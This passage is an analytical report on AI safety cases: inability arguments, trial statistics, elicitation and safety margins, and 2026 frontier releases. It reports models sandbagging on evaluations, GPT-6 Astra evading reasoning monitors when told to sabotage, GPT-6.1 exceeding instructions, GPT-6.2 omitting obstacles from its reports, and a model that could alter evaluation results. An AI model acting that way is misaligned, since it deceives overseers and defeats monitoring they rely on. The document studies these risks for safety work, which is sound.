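Engineers in dangerous industries have long had to make arguments of this kind in writing. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It dates from 1965, when the UK formally introduced it for nuclear power, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers start it when development begins and revise it until they retire the system, so new evidence can overturn it at any time.

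*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to AI. A developer would state how and for how long it plans to deploy a system, list the outcomes it considers unacceptable, and argue that the chance of a catastrophe is below some threshold, such as 0.1%, with lower thresholds for worse outcomes. The paper also recommends that regulators read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case.

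The simplest safety case is that the system couldn't cause the harm in any realistic setting, even if the developer published the weights and removed every restriction. This is called an inability argument. Other safety cases rely on safeguards or on the system's good behaviour to prevent harm that the system may be able to cause.

### The chain of claims

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) presents an inability argument for hacking that is based on four claims. In its main example, a person without technical expertise wants to attack critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model can't raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting weaknesses.

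| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The harm requires certain abilities | An analysis of who might attack, how, and what, checked by outside experts | A route to the harm that nobody listed |
| The proxy tasks are no harder than the harm | Scores on the same tasks from people of known skill | Tasks that are harder than a real attack |
| Elicitation was at least as strong as any adversary's | Records of the prompts, tools and fine-tuning, with independent review | Private data, later techniques or sandbagging |
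| The model still failed | Scores and transcripts from enough runs | Too few runs, or scoring errors |

For the first claim, Goemans and colleagues suggest testing the easiest attacks that would do unacceptable harm. If the model can't manage those, it probably can't manage harder ones. This saves a lot of work, but it assumes that attacks people find harder are generally harder for the model too. GPT-5.6 Sol's results give reason to doubt that, because it failed most of the easy challenges and solved some of the hard ones.

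The template includes no tests for new forms of attack. The developer monitors for such attacks after release, promises to revise the safety case if any appear, and keeps the ability to take the system offline. Goemans and colleagues admit that harm could come faster than monitoring can detect it, and that a company has strong incentives not to withdraw its product. So even this inability argument depends partly on the developer's ability to respond, an ability it largely gives up if it publishes the weights.

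The second claim needs human baselines. Suppose apprentices solve 40% of the proxy tasks without AI and non-experts solve 10%. If non-experts with the model solve only 12%, the developer has some evidence that the model doesn't raise them to apprentice level. Without those baselines, the 12% would mean very little. The developer has a commercial incentive to choose tasks its model does badly on, which is one reason to have outsiders check the choice.

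Many existing tests can't provide this kind of evidence. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmarks usually cover only one step on the way to misuse, such as knowing dangerous facts. Its framework covers three steps, but the AI judge that grades two of them gave scores about 18 and 24 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than human experts did. The paper therefore uses the scores to rank models, not to measure absolute risk. Showing that a system cannot do something requires an absolute measure, because the least dangerous of twelve models could still be too dangerous to release.

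The third claim requires more elicitation when the adversary is more capable. A modest effort may be enough to represent an unskilled attacker. For the most capable attackers, Goemans and colleagues recommend refining the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and further work brings little improvement. Even then, a state might have better training data than the testers, such as a private collection of software vulnerabilities.

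The first claim is probably the weakest, because no experiment can show that a list of routes to harm is complete. Goemans and colleagues call this kind of uncertainty "perhaps the core challenge" for AI safety cases. Developers can check the other claims by testing people, trying the elicitation method on models with known hidden abilities, and running more trials. But if the developer publishes the weights, the third claim is about as weak as the first, because the adversary could be anyone who ever downloads the model.

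The conclusion needs all four claims, so moderate doubts about each add up. If each independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 66%. To be 99% sure of all four, a developer would have to be about 99.75% sure of each. If any claim is false, the model's failure on the tests no longer shows that it is safe, though the model may still be safe.

### No successes in n trials

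The fourth claim looks like a plain fact, since the testers can count the failures. But a model that failed every time may still succeed occasionally. If its true success rate is p, it fails n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

A model with a higher success rate than this would succeed at least once in more than 95% of such tests. The approximation works well when n is above about 20.

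| Trials, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of missing an ability that works once in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 26% | 99% |
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 300 | 1% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

A system that fails 300 times in a row could still have a success rate of 1%, which would produce 10,000 successes in a million attempts. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a success. At $10 each, the average cost of AISI's longer hacking runs, those trials would cost $30 million.

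A 1% success rate matters most when attempts are cheap and easy to check. If each attempt costs $10, an attacker would pay $1,000 per success on average. A 1% chance is much less useful if every attempt takes months in a laboratory.

Proving that a system can do something takes far fewer trials than showing that it cannot. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, in three of ten runs. Those runs prove that it can complete the attack, although they give only a rough estimate of how often it would succeed, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 65%.

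The 3/n rule also requires independent trials. Suppose testers run a model 30 times on each of ten tasks, and it fails all 300 runs. If the model always succeeds at tasks it can do and always fails at the rest, the repeated runs add no information. The testers have sampled only ten tasks, so the model might be able to do up to 26% of similar ones.

The bound also applies only to uses that resemble the tests, so it doesn't cover an attacker who finds a better prompt.

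### Forecasts for large numbers of queries

Tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to use a small test in which nothing went wrong to estimate what will happen at a larger scale.

Jones and colleagues measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a harmful answer, rather than only recording whether each answer was harmful. A query that the model refuses nearly every time may still have, for example, a one-in-a-million chance of producing dangerous instructions. They can estimate this chance by asking the same query many times, or calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer from the scores the model gives each possible next token.

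They then look at how the highest elicitation probabilities grow as they add queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. They found that it roughly follows

−log Q(n) = A × n^(−b),

where A and b are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest queries in the test.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 produces the instructions once in a million tries, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so once in 10,000. The power of ten has fallen by a third, from six to four. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, the riskiest query in 10,000 works about once in 460 tries, the riskiest in 100,000 once in 60, and the riskiest in a million once in 15. A developer could therefore expect a serious failure that it had never seen in testing.

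Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, the estimate was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across their settings, forecasts of the riskiest query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

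The forecasts are reliable only if later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Attackers who learn from each refusal will break that condition. The experiments also covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the test, so forecasts for billions of queries are less certain.

The method works better for rare answers than for long tasks, because a developer can calculate the probability of one short harmful answer with little compute, but not the probability that an agent will complete a 32-step attack. It is therefore most useful for estimating how often a model will reveal information it has already learned, which is evidence about its propensity and safeguards more than about what it cannot do.

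### The 2026 biology trial

A null result can be weak evidence even in a large and careful experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

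The participants had 39 four-hour sessions and no instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using AI. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a laboratory virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The trial does not show that AI gave no help, because its results are compatible with AI making beginners much less successful or more than doubling their success rate. The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of beginners succeed without AI, the share who succeed with it could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%.

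The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Assuming a 5% false-alarm rate, someone who gave such an effect a 50% chance before the trial should still give it about a 40% chance after the null result. By a standard approximation, a 90% chance of detecting the effect would have required about 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as the trial had.

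Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model to get a more precise estimate. It suggests that AI makes beginners about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 86% probability that the effect is positive. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it. The researchers chose the combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

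For a safety case, the upper end of the interval matters more than whether the result is statistically significant. A developer should decide before the trial how large an effect would be unacceptable, and claim that the system lacks the capability only if the whole interval is below that level. This trial would support that claim for beginners using mid-2025 models if the limit were a fivefold increase per task, but not if it were a doubling.

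The trial may understate how much AI can help someone more determined or better trained. Forty percent of the people with AI never uploaded an image to the model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models are also more than a year old. But participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, so a real attempt would be harder. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

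The result also shows that a high score on a written test doesn't prove that a model can help a beginner in the laboratory. Models were already outperforming experts on written biology benchmarks, yet beginners who used them had trouble getting correct DNA sequences and recognising errors. A null result with beginners still leaves open whether a model could help an expert.

### Stress tests for elicitation

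A developer can test its elicitation method before relying on it. Redwood Research suggests trying the method on models whose hidden abilities are already known, as in the experiments with password-locked models, and repeating the test with models that hide abilities in different ways.

Even if the method recovers the hidden ability in all 20 test models, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 14%, and that assumes real cases resemble the test models. Redwood Research thinks a few varied examples can be persuasive when there is a good theory of why the method works. One such theory is that a model that sandbags may have to reason that it should do badly, so training could improve its score simply by removing that reasoning.

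A stress test can check only abilities that researchers know how to bring out. For example, a model may be able to learn from a month of continuous work, but researchers can't test for this if nobody knows how to get the model to do it. A model might also deliberately underperform on the stress test.

The choice of training tasks can leave another gap, as it did in AISI's auditing game. If a developer trains a model on five dangerous tasks and tests it on five others, training won't penalise a model that sandbags on only one of the test tasks.

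Developers can also look for indirect signs of sandbagging, such as a score well below the trend set by earlier models, or failure on easy tasks alongside success on hard ones. Redwood Research points out that if a sandbagging model underperforms on only a few tasks, the low scores will stand out, but if it underperforms on many, ordinary training is more likely to remove the behaviour. These signs are useful evidence where developers can predict scores well, but they often can't do so for new abilities.

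### Safety margins

A developer can allow for imperfect tests by claiming that a model cannot do a dangerous task only when its abilities fall far short of what the task requires. Clymer and colleagues call this gap a margin of safety. They suggest measuring it by testing the model on easier versions of the task and on the task's separate steps, since a score of zero on the whole task doesn't show how close the model came to succeeding.

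The margin, like the safety buffer that Davidson and colleagues suggest, has to cover later improvements to the model. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once its time horizon on hacking tasks reaches 40 hours, and its tests give an estimate of 5 hours. Even this eightfold margin could be too small. AISI lengthened the estimated horizon of the best models about sevenfold just by raising the token budget. If the developer had tested with a small budget, the same increase would take its model to 35 hours, and a harness that added another 15% would take it past 40.

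The developer should therefore put as much effort into elicitation as it can before measuring the margin, so that the margin is left for improvements it can't make itself. Goemans and colleagues recommend a cautious threshold to cover unpublished techniques and better training data. The margin also has to last. If the time horizon of new models doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, three doublings take about 14 months. A safety case with an eightfold margin would therefore provide little evidence about a model released a year later.

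A large margin can make an inability argument very strong. Clymer and colleagues give GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, as an example of a system that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe however people use it. But they rate such arguments as weak for much more powerful systems. An AI that could do half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities that the tests look for, which would leave no margin.

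### Where developers still claim inability

Researchers have expected since at least 2024 that inability arguments will stop working. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on them and later ones would not, and *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) expects them to fail for sufficiently advanced systems. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* (January 2025) quoted Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicting that "inability arguments will fail over the next year".

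He was right about some harms, though not all of them within a year. OpenAI no longer claims that its best models lack dangerous hacking ability, and Anthropic has made a similar change in biology. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports that Anthropic gave older models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, lighter safeguards because it considered them too weak to give a skilled user meaningful help with dangerous biological research. Anthropic says this is no longer true of its newer models.

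Anthropic divides the danger from chemical and biological weapons into two levels, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. It treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 abilities but not CB-2 abilities, and it released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections. It also found that Claude Opus 5.5, launched in September 2026, does not reach CB-2. Anthropic therefore relies on safeguards for known weapons but still makes an inability claim for new ones.

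That claim was already uncertain in June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, places Mythos 5 below the CB-2 threshold but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It adds that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Both statements suggest that the safety margin was not large.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined Anthropic's conclusion that the model did not reach CB-2, meaning that it could not replace the extremely specialised expertise a well-funded team would need to design and use a new weapon. Anthropic ran both automated tests and tests with human participants, and the review found that the assessment depended heavily on the human tests. As far as MCNAIR knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 was an RNA design task that Anthropic had introduced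 in May 2026 with an earlier model.

Tests with human experts are probably the right kind for this threshold, because a quiz can't show whether a model could replace a specialist. But they are slow and expensive, so they tend to be small. If ten expert teams each tried to design something new with a model's help and all failed, the 95% upper confidence bound on their success rate would still be 26%. In practice, the conclusion would rest on the experts' judgement of how close the teams came, and experts could reasonably disagree about that.

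For weaker models, Anthropic can argue by comparison. It concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 does not cross its threshold for automated AI research because the model scored below Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. This is a sensible way to save work, but it depends on the original finding about the stronger model, and a mistake there would carry over to every model compared with it. It also assumes that a model that scores lower on every test has no dangerous ability that the stronger one lacks. That assumption is less safe when abilities are uneven.

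The threshold can also change. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Companies have good reasons to revise a threshold as they learn more about a risk, but anyone comparing the June finding for Mythos 5 with those for later models has to check whether "does not reach CB-2" still refers to the same level of ability.

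## Releasing a system whose dangerous abilities cannot be ruled out

A developer that can't rule out a dangerous ability in its model can still make a case for release. It can assume the model has the ability and argue that something else will keep the harm acceptably small, such as safeguards, limits on who can use the model, or how the model itself tends to behave.

### Arguments that assume the ability is present

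The earlier release example, with a benefit of 10 and a loss of 400, shows how effective the protections must be. If the developer assumes the model has the ability, the protections have to prevent at least 97.5% of the loss, because the remaining 2.5% equals the benefit. If the developer thinks there is only an even chance that the model has the ability, the protections still have to prevent at least 95%.

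Protections can be worth having long before the developer is confident that the ability exists. Suppose they prevent 99% of the loss of 400 but lower the benefit from 10 to 9 because they block some legitimate work. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, the expected value of release is 9 − 4p with the protections and 10 − 400p without them. The protections are better whenever p is above about 0.25%. This is the reasoning behind precautionary classification, in which a developer treats a model as having crossed a capability threshold because it can't show that the model hasn't.

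#### Safeguards

A developer that relies on safeguards needs evidence from tests in which attackers adapt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in hacking-related jailbreak tests (attempts to get around a model's refusals), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once.

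Real attempts aren't independent, and customers also face classifiers and account checks that this test left out. The relevant figure is how often all the defences together hold against a realistic number of attempts. OpenAI measures something close to this for the model alone, which passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. OpenAI also uses attackers that were not used to train the model, which helps show whether the model also resists unfamiliar methods.

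#### Limited access

Restricting access reduces the number of people who might misuse the model. If one customer in 100,000 would attempt an attack, ten million customers would include about 100 attackers, while 10,000 vetted users would include an average of 0.1. The developer needs evidence that its vetting works, that outsiders can't easily take over an approved account, and that thieves can't copy the weights.

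#### Dispositions

An argument based on a model's dispositions has to cover harm that the model might cause while working for an honest user. The main evidence is how the model behaves when a test gives it an opportunity to break the rules. These tests may miss rare failures, and a model that recognises the test may behave unusually well. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised the alignment section of the model's system card to say that seeing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

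#### Abilities missing from the list

All three arguments become weaker if the model has a dangerous ability that nobody has thought of. The argument from filters weakens most, because developers build filters for particular subjects. Suppose that 90% of the possible loss comes from abilities on the developer's list and the filters prevent 99% of that part, but they miss the other 10%, which comes from unlisted abilities. Then 10.9% of the possible loss remains, over four times the 2.5% limit. Better filters for the listed abilities can't bring it under the limit. With filters that prevent 99% of the listed losses, unlisted abilities would have to account for less than about 1.5% of the possible loss to meet the limit.

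Limited access protects better against unlisted harms, because unvetted people who can't use the model can't use its undiscovered abilities. Good dispositions could also protect against these harms, provided that the model applies them in situations unlike those in its training. Whether it will is hard to test in advance, because the developer hasn't foreseen the harms.

### Claude Opus 4 and precautionary classification

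In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections as a precaution. The threshold for these protections was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explained that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule it out as it had for every earlier model.

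In one of Anthropic's trials, people who drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. The company didn't know to what extent better plans would lead to more weapons. In the later biology trial, models that did well on written tests gave beginners no clear advantage in the laboratory, which suggests that the connection may be weak.

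Anthropic added classifiers that block a narrow range of dangerous exchanges, and more than 100 security controls to make the weights harder to steal. Keeping the range narrow limited disruption to ordinary customers, but left the model's general training to handle other harms. The security controls are more broadly useful because they also protect against the theft of a model with abilities that nobody has noticed.

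The company still relied on inability arguments to conclude that Opus 4 did not need the next level of protection, ASL-4, and that its weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, did not need ASL-3. A developer that classifies a model as a precaution usually has to make an argument of this kind, because it must decide how much protection to assume the model needs. If Opus 4 had been well past the ASL-3 threshold, protections designed for that level might have been too weak.

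### Claude Mythos Preview and restricted release

In April 2026, Anthropic had clear evidence that Claude Mythos Preview could find previously unknown software vulnerabilities and write working attacks on them. It was still unclear how much harm this would do, because AISI's cyber ranges had no active defenders.

Anthropic gave access to the model to selected companies and organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing, rather than offering it to the public. The aim was for them to find and repair weaknesses before attackers had a comparable model. Defenders keep this advantage only until a rival releases something similar, and GPT-5.5 soon reached about the same level. The advantage also depends on the repairs, because attackers can still exploit a vulnerability that defenders have found but not yet fixed.

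According to the model's system card, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. Anthropic deserves credit for being more cautious than its own rules, but those rules would have allowed a general release of the strongest hacking model then known, so the public was relying on the company's discretion.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical designation

OpenAI first took a precautionary position on GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported that the company had said it could not rule out Astra reaching the Critical level for hacking. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached that level.

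A model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on well-protected targets when given only a high-level goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to write attacks for known vulnerabilities. Astra might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than Sol on this test and used far fewer tokens. During the test, it also found two zero-days and used them in an attack.

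Experts then worked with Astra to attack a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra built an attack that began when the browser opened a file, escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an account with no special privileges full control.

These results make it hard to doubt that Astra has a dangerous ability. They don't quite show that it meets the threshold as worded, because a browser and an operating system are not "many" critical systems, and the second condition concerns complete attacks. OpenAI had to extrapolate, and it chose the stricter classification. If a developer waited for proof covering every system in the definition, it would have to release a model with much weaker protections in the meantime.

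Before release, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back the largest run until 28 August. It also encrypted saved copies of the model, required alignment tests before internal use, and began with a period of restricted internal deployment. At release, it limited the most advanced hacking work to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The standard version has stronger refusals and refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that look risky.

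OpenAI also put a monitor on the public version that reads the model's reasoning and can stop a task that seems unauthorised. But OpenAI's tests had shown that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* rightly treats this as more significant because the model is also the first to reach Critical. The argument for release relies more on monitoring as the dangerous ability grows, and this monitor had become less dependable.

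OpenAI concluded that the safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. It has published more evidence than most companies do, but OpenAI itself judged the remaining risk acceptable.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and decisions about behaviour

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour, a decision it announced on 28 September. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) adds that OpenAI was also dissatisfied with how the model reported its work to users.

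Outsiders can't tell from the public statements how often GPT-6.1 went beyond its instructions, or what rate would have been acceptable. They can at least argue about a capability threshold, because its definition is published. OpenAI's "bar" for behaviour was a judgement that outsiders couldn't check, although in this case it led the company to give up a release.

Dangerous abilities and dangerous behaviour call for different remedies. If a model can write cyberattacks, the developer can refuse such requests or restrict access to customers it trusts. Neither measure helps much if a model exceeds its instructions while doing ordinary work, because trusted customers are affected too. The developer has to retrain the model, give it fewer permissions or watch it more closely instead. Retraining can remove the behaviour altogether, but it can also teach the model to hide it. Persistence affects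 both ability and behaviour, since a model that keeps trying will succeed at more tasks and also find more ways around restrictions.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz's critical review of the system card, quotes the card's main findings. OpenAI again placed the model at Critical for hacking and at High, the level below, for biology and chemistry. It was also the first model OpenAI had released to customers at High for AI self-improvement, which concerns how much a model can contribute to AI research.

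GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Poor reporting was one of the reasons OpenAI had given for withholding GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may still have been much better than GPT-6.1, the model it replaced, but readers can't judge that without results for GPT-6.1.

GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of evaluation awareness. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground, and the formula given earlier supports his argument. For example, if the share of tests that a model recognises rises from 50% to 75%, an unchanged rate of observed misbehaviour would mean that the true rate had doubled. These percentages are invented, and awareness doesn't always change behaviour, but equal scores are weaker evidence of good behaviour when a model shows more signs of recognising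 tests.

OpenAI's own biology tests showed little change from GPT-6 Astra. An outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, while SecureBio found gains on some tests and losses on others. Mowshowitz's best explanation is that the model recognised the tests and underperformed. That is possible, but evaluators who use different tasks and elicitation methods often get different results even from a model that isn't underperforming. Either way, releasing the model at High rather than Critical in biology depended on claiming that it lacked Critical abilities, and the evidence for that claim conflicted. OpenAI says it has begun preparing for a model that reaches Critical.

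The company also had to adjust what the model would refuse, after finding that it resisted jailbreaks less well. It planned to offer a version with fewer hacking refusals only to a small group with separate approval, called Daybreak Red. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* nevertheless said the release put on open sale the abilities that OpenAI had limited to vetted security teams two weeks earlier. That may be true of the underlying model, but customers get it with its safeguards on. Only someone who can defeat those safeguards would get the restricted abilities, so the weaker resistance to jailbreaks matters more here than a small change in ability would.

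One self-improvement danger that OpenAI describes is that a model could corrupt research that later decisions depend on, for example by altering evaluation results. The change might look like ordinary work and do no immediate harm, but it would undermine the tests that OpenAI uses to decide whether the next model is safe. Limits on customers' access would not prevent this, because the model would be working for OpenAI's own researchers.

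### Staged release as a continuing test

A developer can release a model to a few users, watch what happens, and then give more people access. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model went first to a limited set of organisations in the company's Daybreak Access programme, and that ordinary ChatGPT subscribers and outside software developers would follow "in the coming days".

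How much each stage reveals depends on how many tasks the model does and how many failures the developer would notice. If a monitor detects a fraction d of serious failures, and n independent tasks produce none that it detects, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about

3 / (n × d).

After 100,000 tasks, with a monitor that catches half of the failures, the upper bound on the rate of serious failures is 0.006%. At ten million tasks a day, that would allow up to 600 serious failures daily. A developer should therefore widen access in several stages. A stage that lasts a few days will mostly reveal problems that are common and quick to appear.

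The choice of early users also affects what the developer learns. Vetted organisations are good at revealing whether a model exceeds its instructions, because they give it long and complicated work. But they reveal very little about misuse, because the developer chose them for being unlikely to attack anyone. A first stage without incidents is therefore some evidence about the model's behaviour, but almost no evidence about how well the safeguards will work against criminals.

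#### Triggers for testing again

Any change to a model or how people use it, such as further training, new tools or a larger token budget, can make old test results out of date. A new jailbreak or an incident can undermine the argument that its safeguards are adequate, even if the model hasn't changed.

Developers also need a timetable for testing, because elicitation improves gradually, with no single event to prompt a new test. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment once a model had four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Fixed triggers are crude, but they prevent a company from postponing tests case by case.

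#### Limits of monitoring

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can see requests, answers, the model's actions and often its reasoning. It can look for patterns across conversations and can close accounts. It can't see what a customer does with an answer after copying it, and it may miss an attacker who divides a project among several accounts or several companies' models.

Monitoring for rare harms also produces many false alarms. Suppose 100 of ten million daily tasks are harmful, and a monitor catches 95 of them while wrongly flagging one harmless task in 1,000. It will raise about 10,000 false alarms a day, and fewer than 1% of its alerts will be real. OpenAI warns that Astra's monitor may interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks that have nothing to do with hacking. ChatGPT users may be asked to review a paused action and continue, while tasks run through the company's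 programming interface stop.

When monitoring finds a problem, a company can add a filter, reduce permissions or withdraw the model. None of this works once the weights are published, because people can run their own copies without the developer's filters and monitors. A company considering publishing the weights has to argue either that the model can't cause the harm or that its release would add little to what people can already do.

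Someone can also copy some of a hosted model's abilities through distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's answers. The second model has none of the original's safeguards. OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation for GPT-6.2. These can slow copying, but withdrawing the original model does not remove existing copies.

### Rules on elicitation and margins

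The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic published version 3.0 of its own *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 and still used that version's definition of Critical hacking ability when it classified Astra.

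| | Elicitation | Allowance for missed ability | If the risk is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | State of the art, and at least a match for realistic misusers | A safety margin for weak elicitation, later improvements and failing safeguards | The company does not proceed until the risk is acceptable |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | Evidence about abilities goes into regular Risk Reports | A judgement about overall risk | No general commitment to pause |
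| OpenAI's framework | Almost no refusals, best available harness, and fine-tuning if the weights will be public | Any single round of elicitation counts as a lower bound | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical |

The EU code has the most explicit rule on margins. It lists the main reasons a test result might be too low and requires companies to allow for each. Companies must also guard against sandbagging during tests and update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

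OpenAI's framework is the most accurate about what capability tests show, because it treats a test result as a lower bound on the system's ability. But it leaves the company to decide how far above that bound the true ability might be. Anthropic's current policy gives the company the most freedom. Its Risk Reports can include evidence that a fixed procedure would leave out, such as interactions between abilities and safeguards, but a reader can't easily tell whether a particular result should have changed the decision.

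None of the three sets a numerical margin, so two companies could follow the same rule in good faith and still disagree about whether the eightfold margin in the previous section's example was enough.

### The November 2026 proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors, and control over the general pace of development.

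In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur describes rules that would require companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release. The rules would cover models with no release date, like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face. Companies also couldn't train or deploy models past specified capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

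Amodei would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model for research on its successors. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. That is shorter than the 18 days SecureBio had for GPT-6.2 Astra, so it allows time to run existing tests but not to build new ones. Even 90 days is less than the five months AISI spent on Zero Energy. The wait applies only to capabilities research. Once Anthropic has cleared a model for internal use, staff can use it for security and safety work during the two weeks, so the wait does not replace containment.

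Anthropic has also delayed pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay affects the training of a new model, not the release of a finished one. Amodei says the company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of its models, and that no incident prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that smaller research projects will continue and recover some of the lost time, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

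Two other measures in the essay concern deployment more directly, so they are closer to the decisions described above. Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, and it had limited internal use of one model until it had done more tests.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also proposed common limits in November. Limits that apply to every leading company would reduce the competitive disadvantage of testing carefully. But they would have to rest on measurements that the companies can't easily influence. Otherwise, each company would have a reason to test less thoroughly so that its results stayed under the limit.

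In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts the assumption behind Anthropic's approach that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Amodei hopes that good practice at one company will lead others to copy it. Mowshowitz replies that this also encourages them to race, and that even the best current practice is "woefully inadequate". The 2026 decisions can't settle this disagreement, because they concern models whose known dangers the companies believed they could contain.

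### Companies that set their own thresholds

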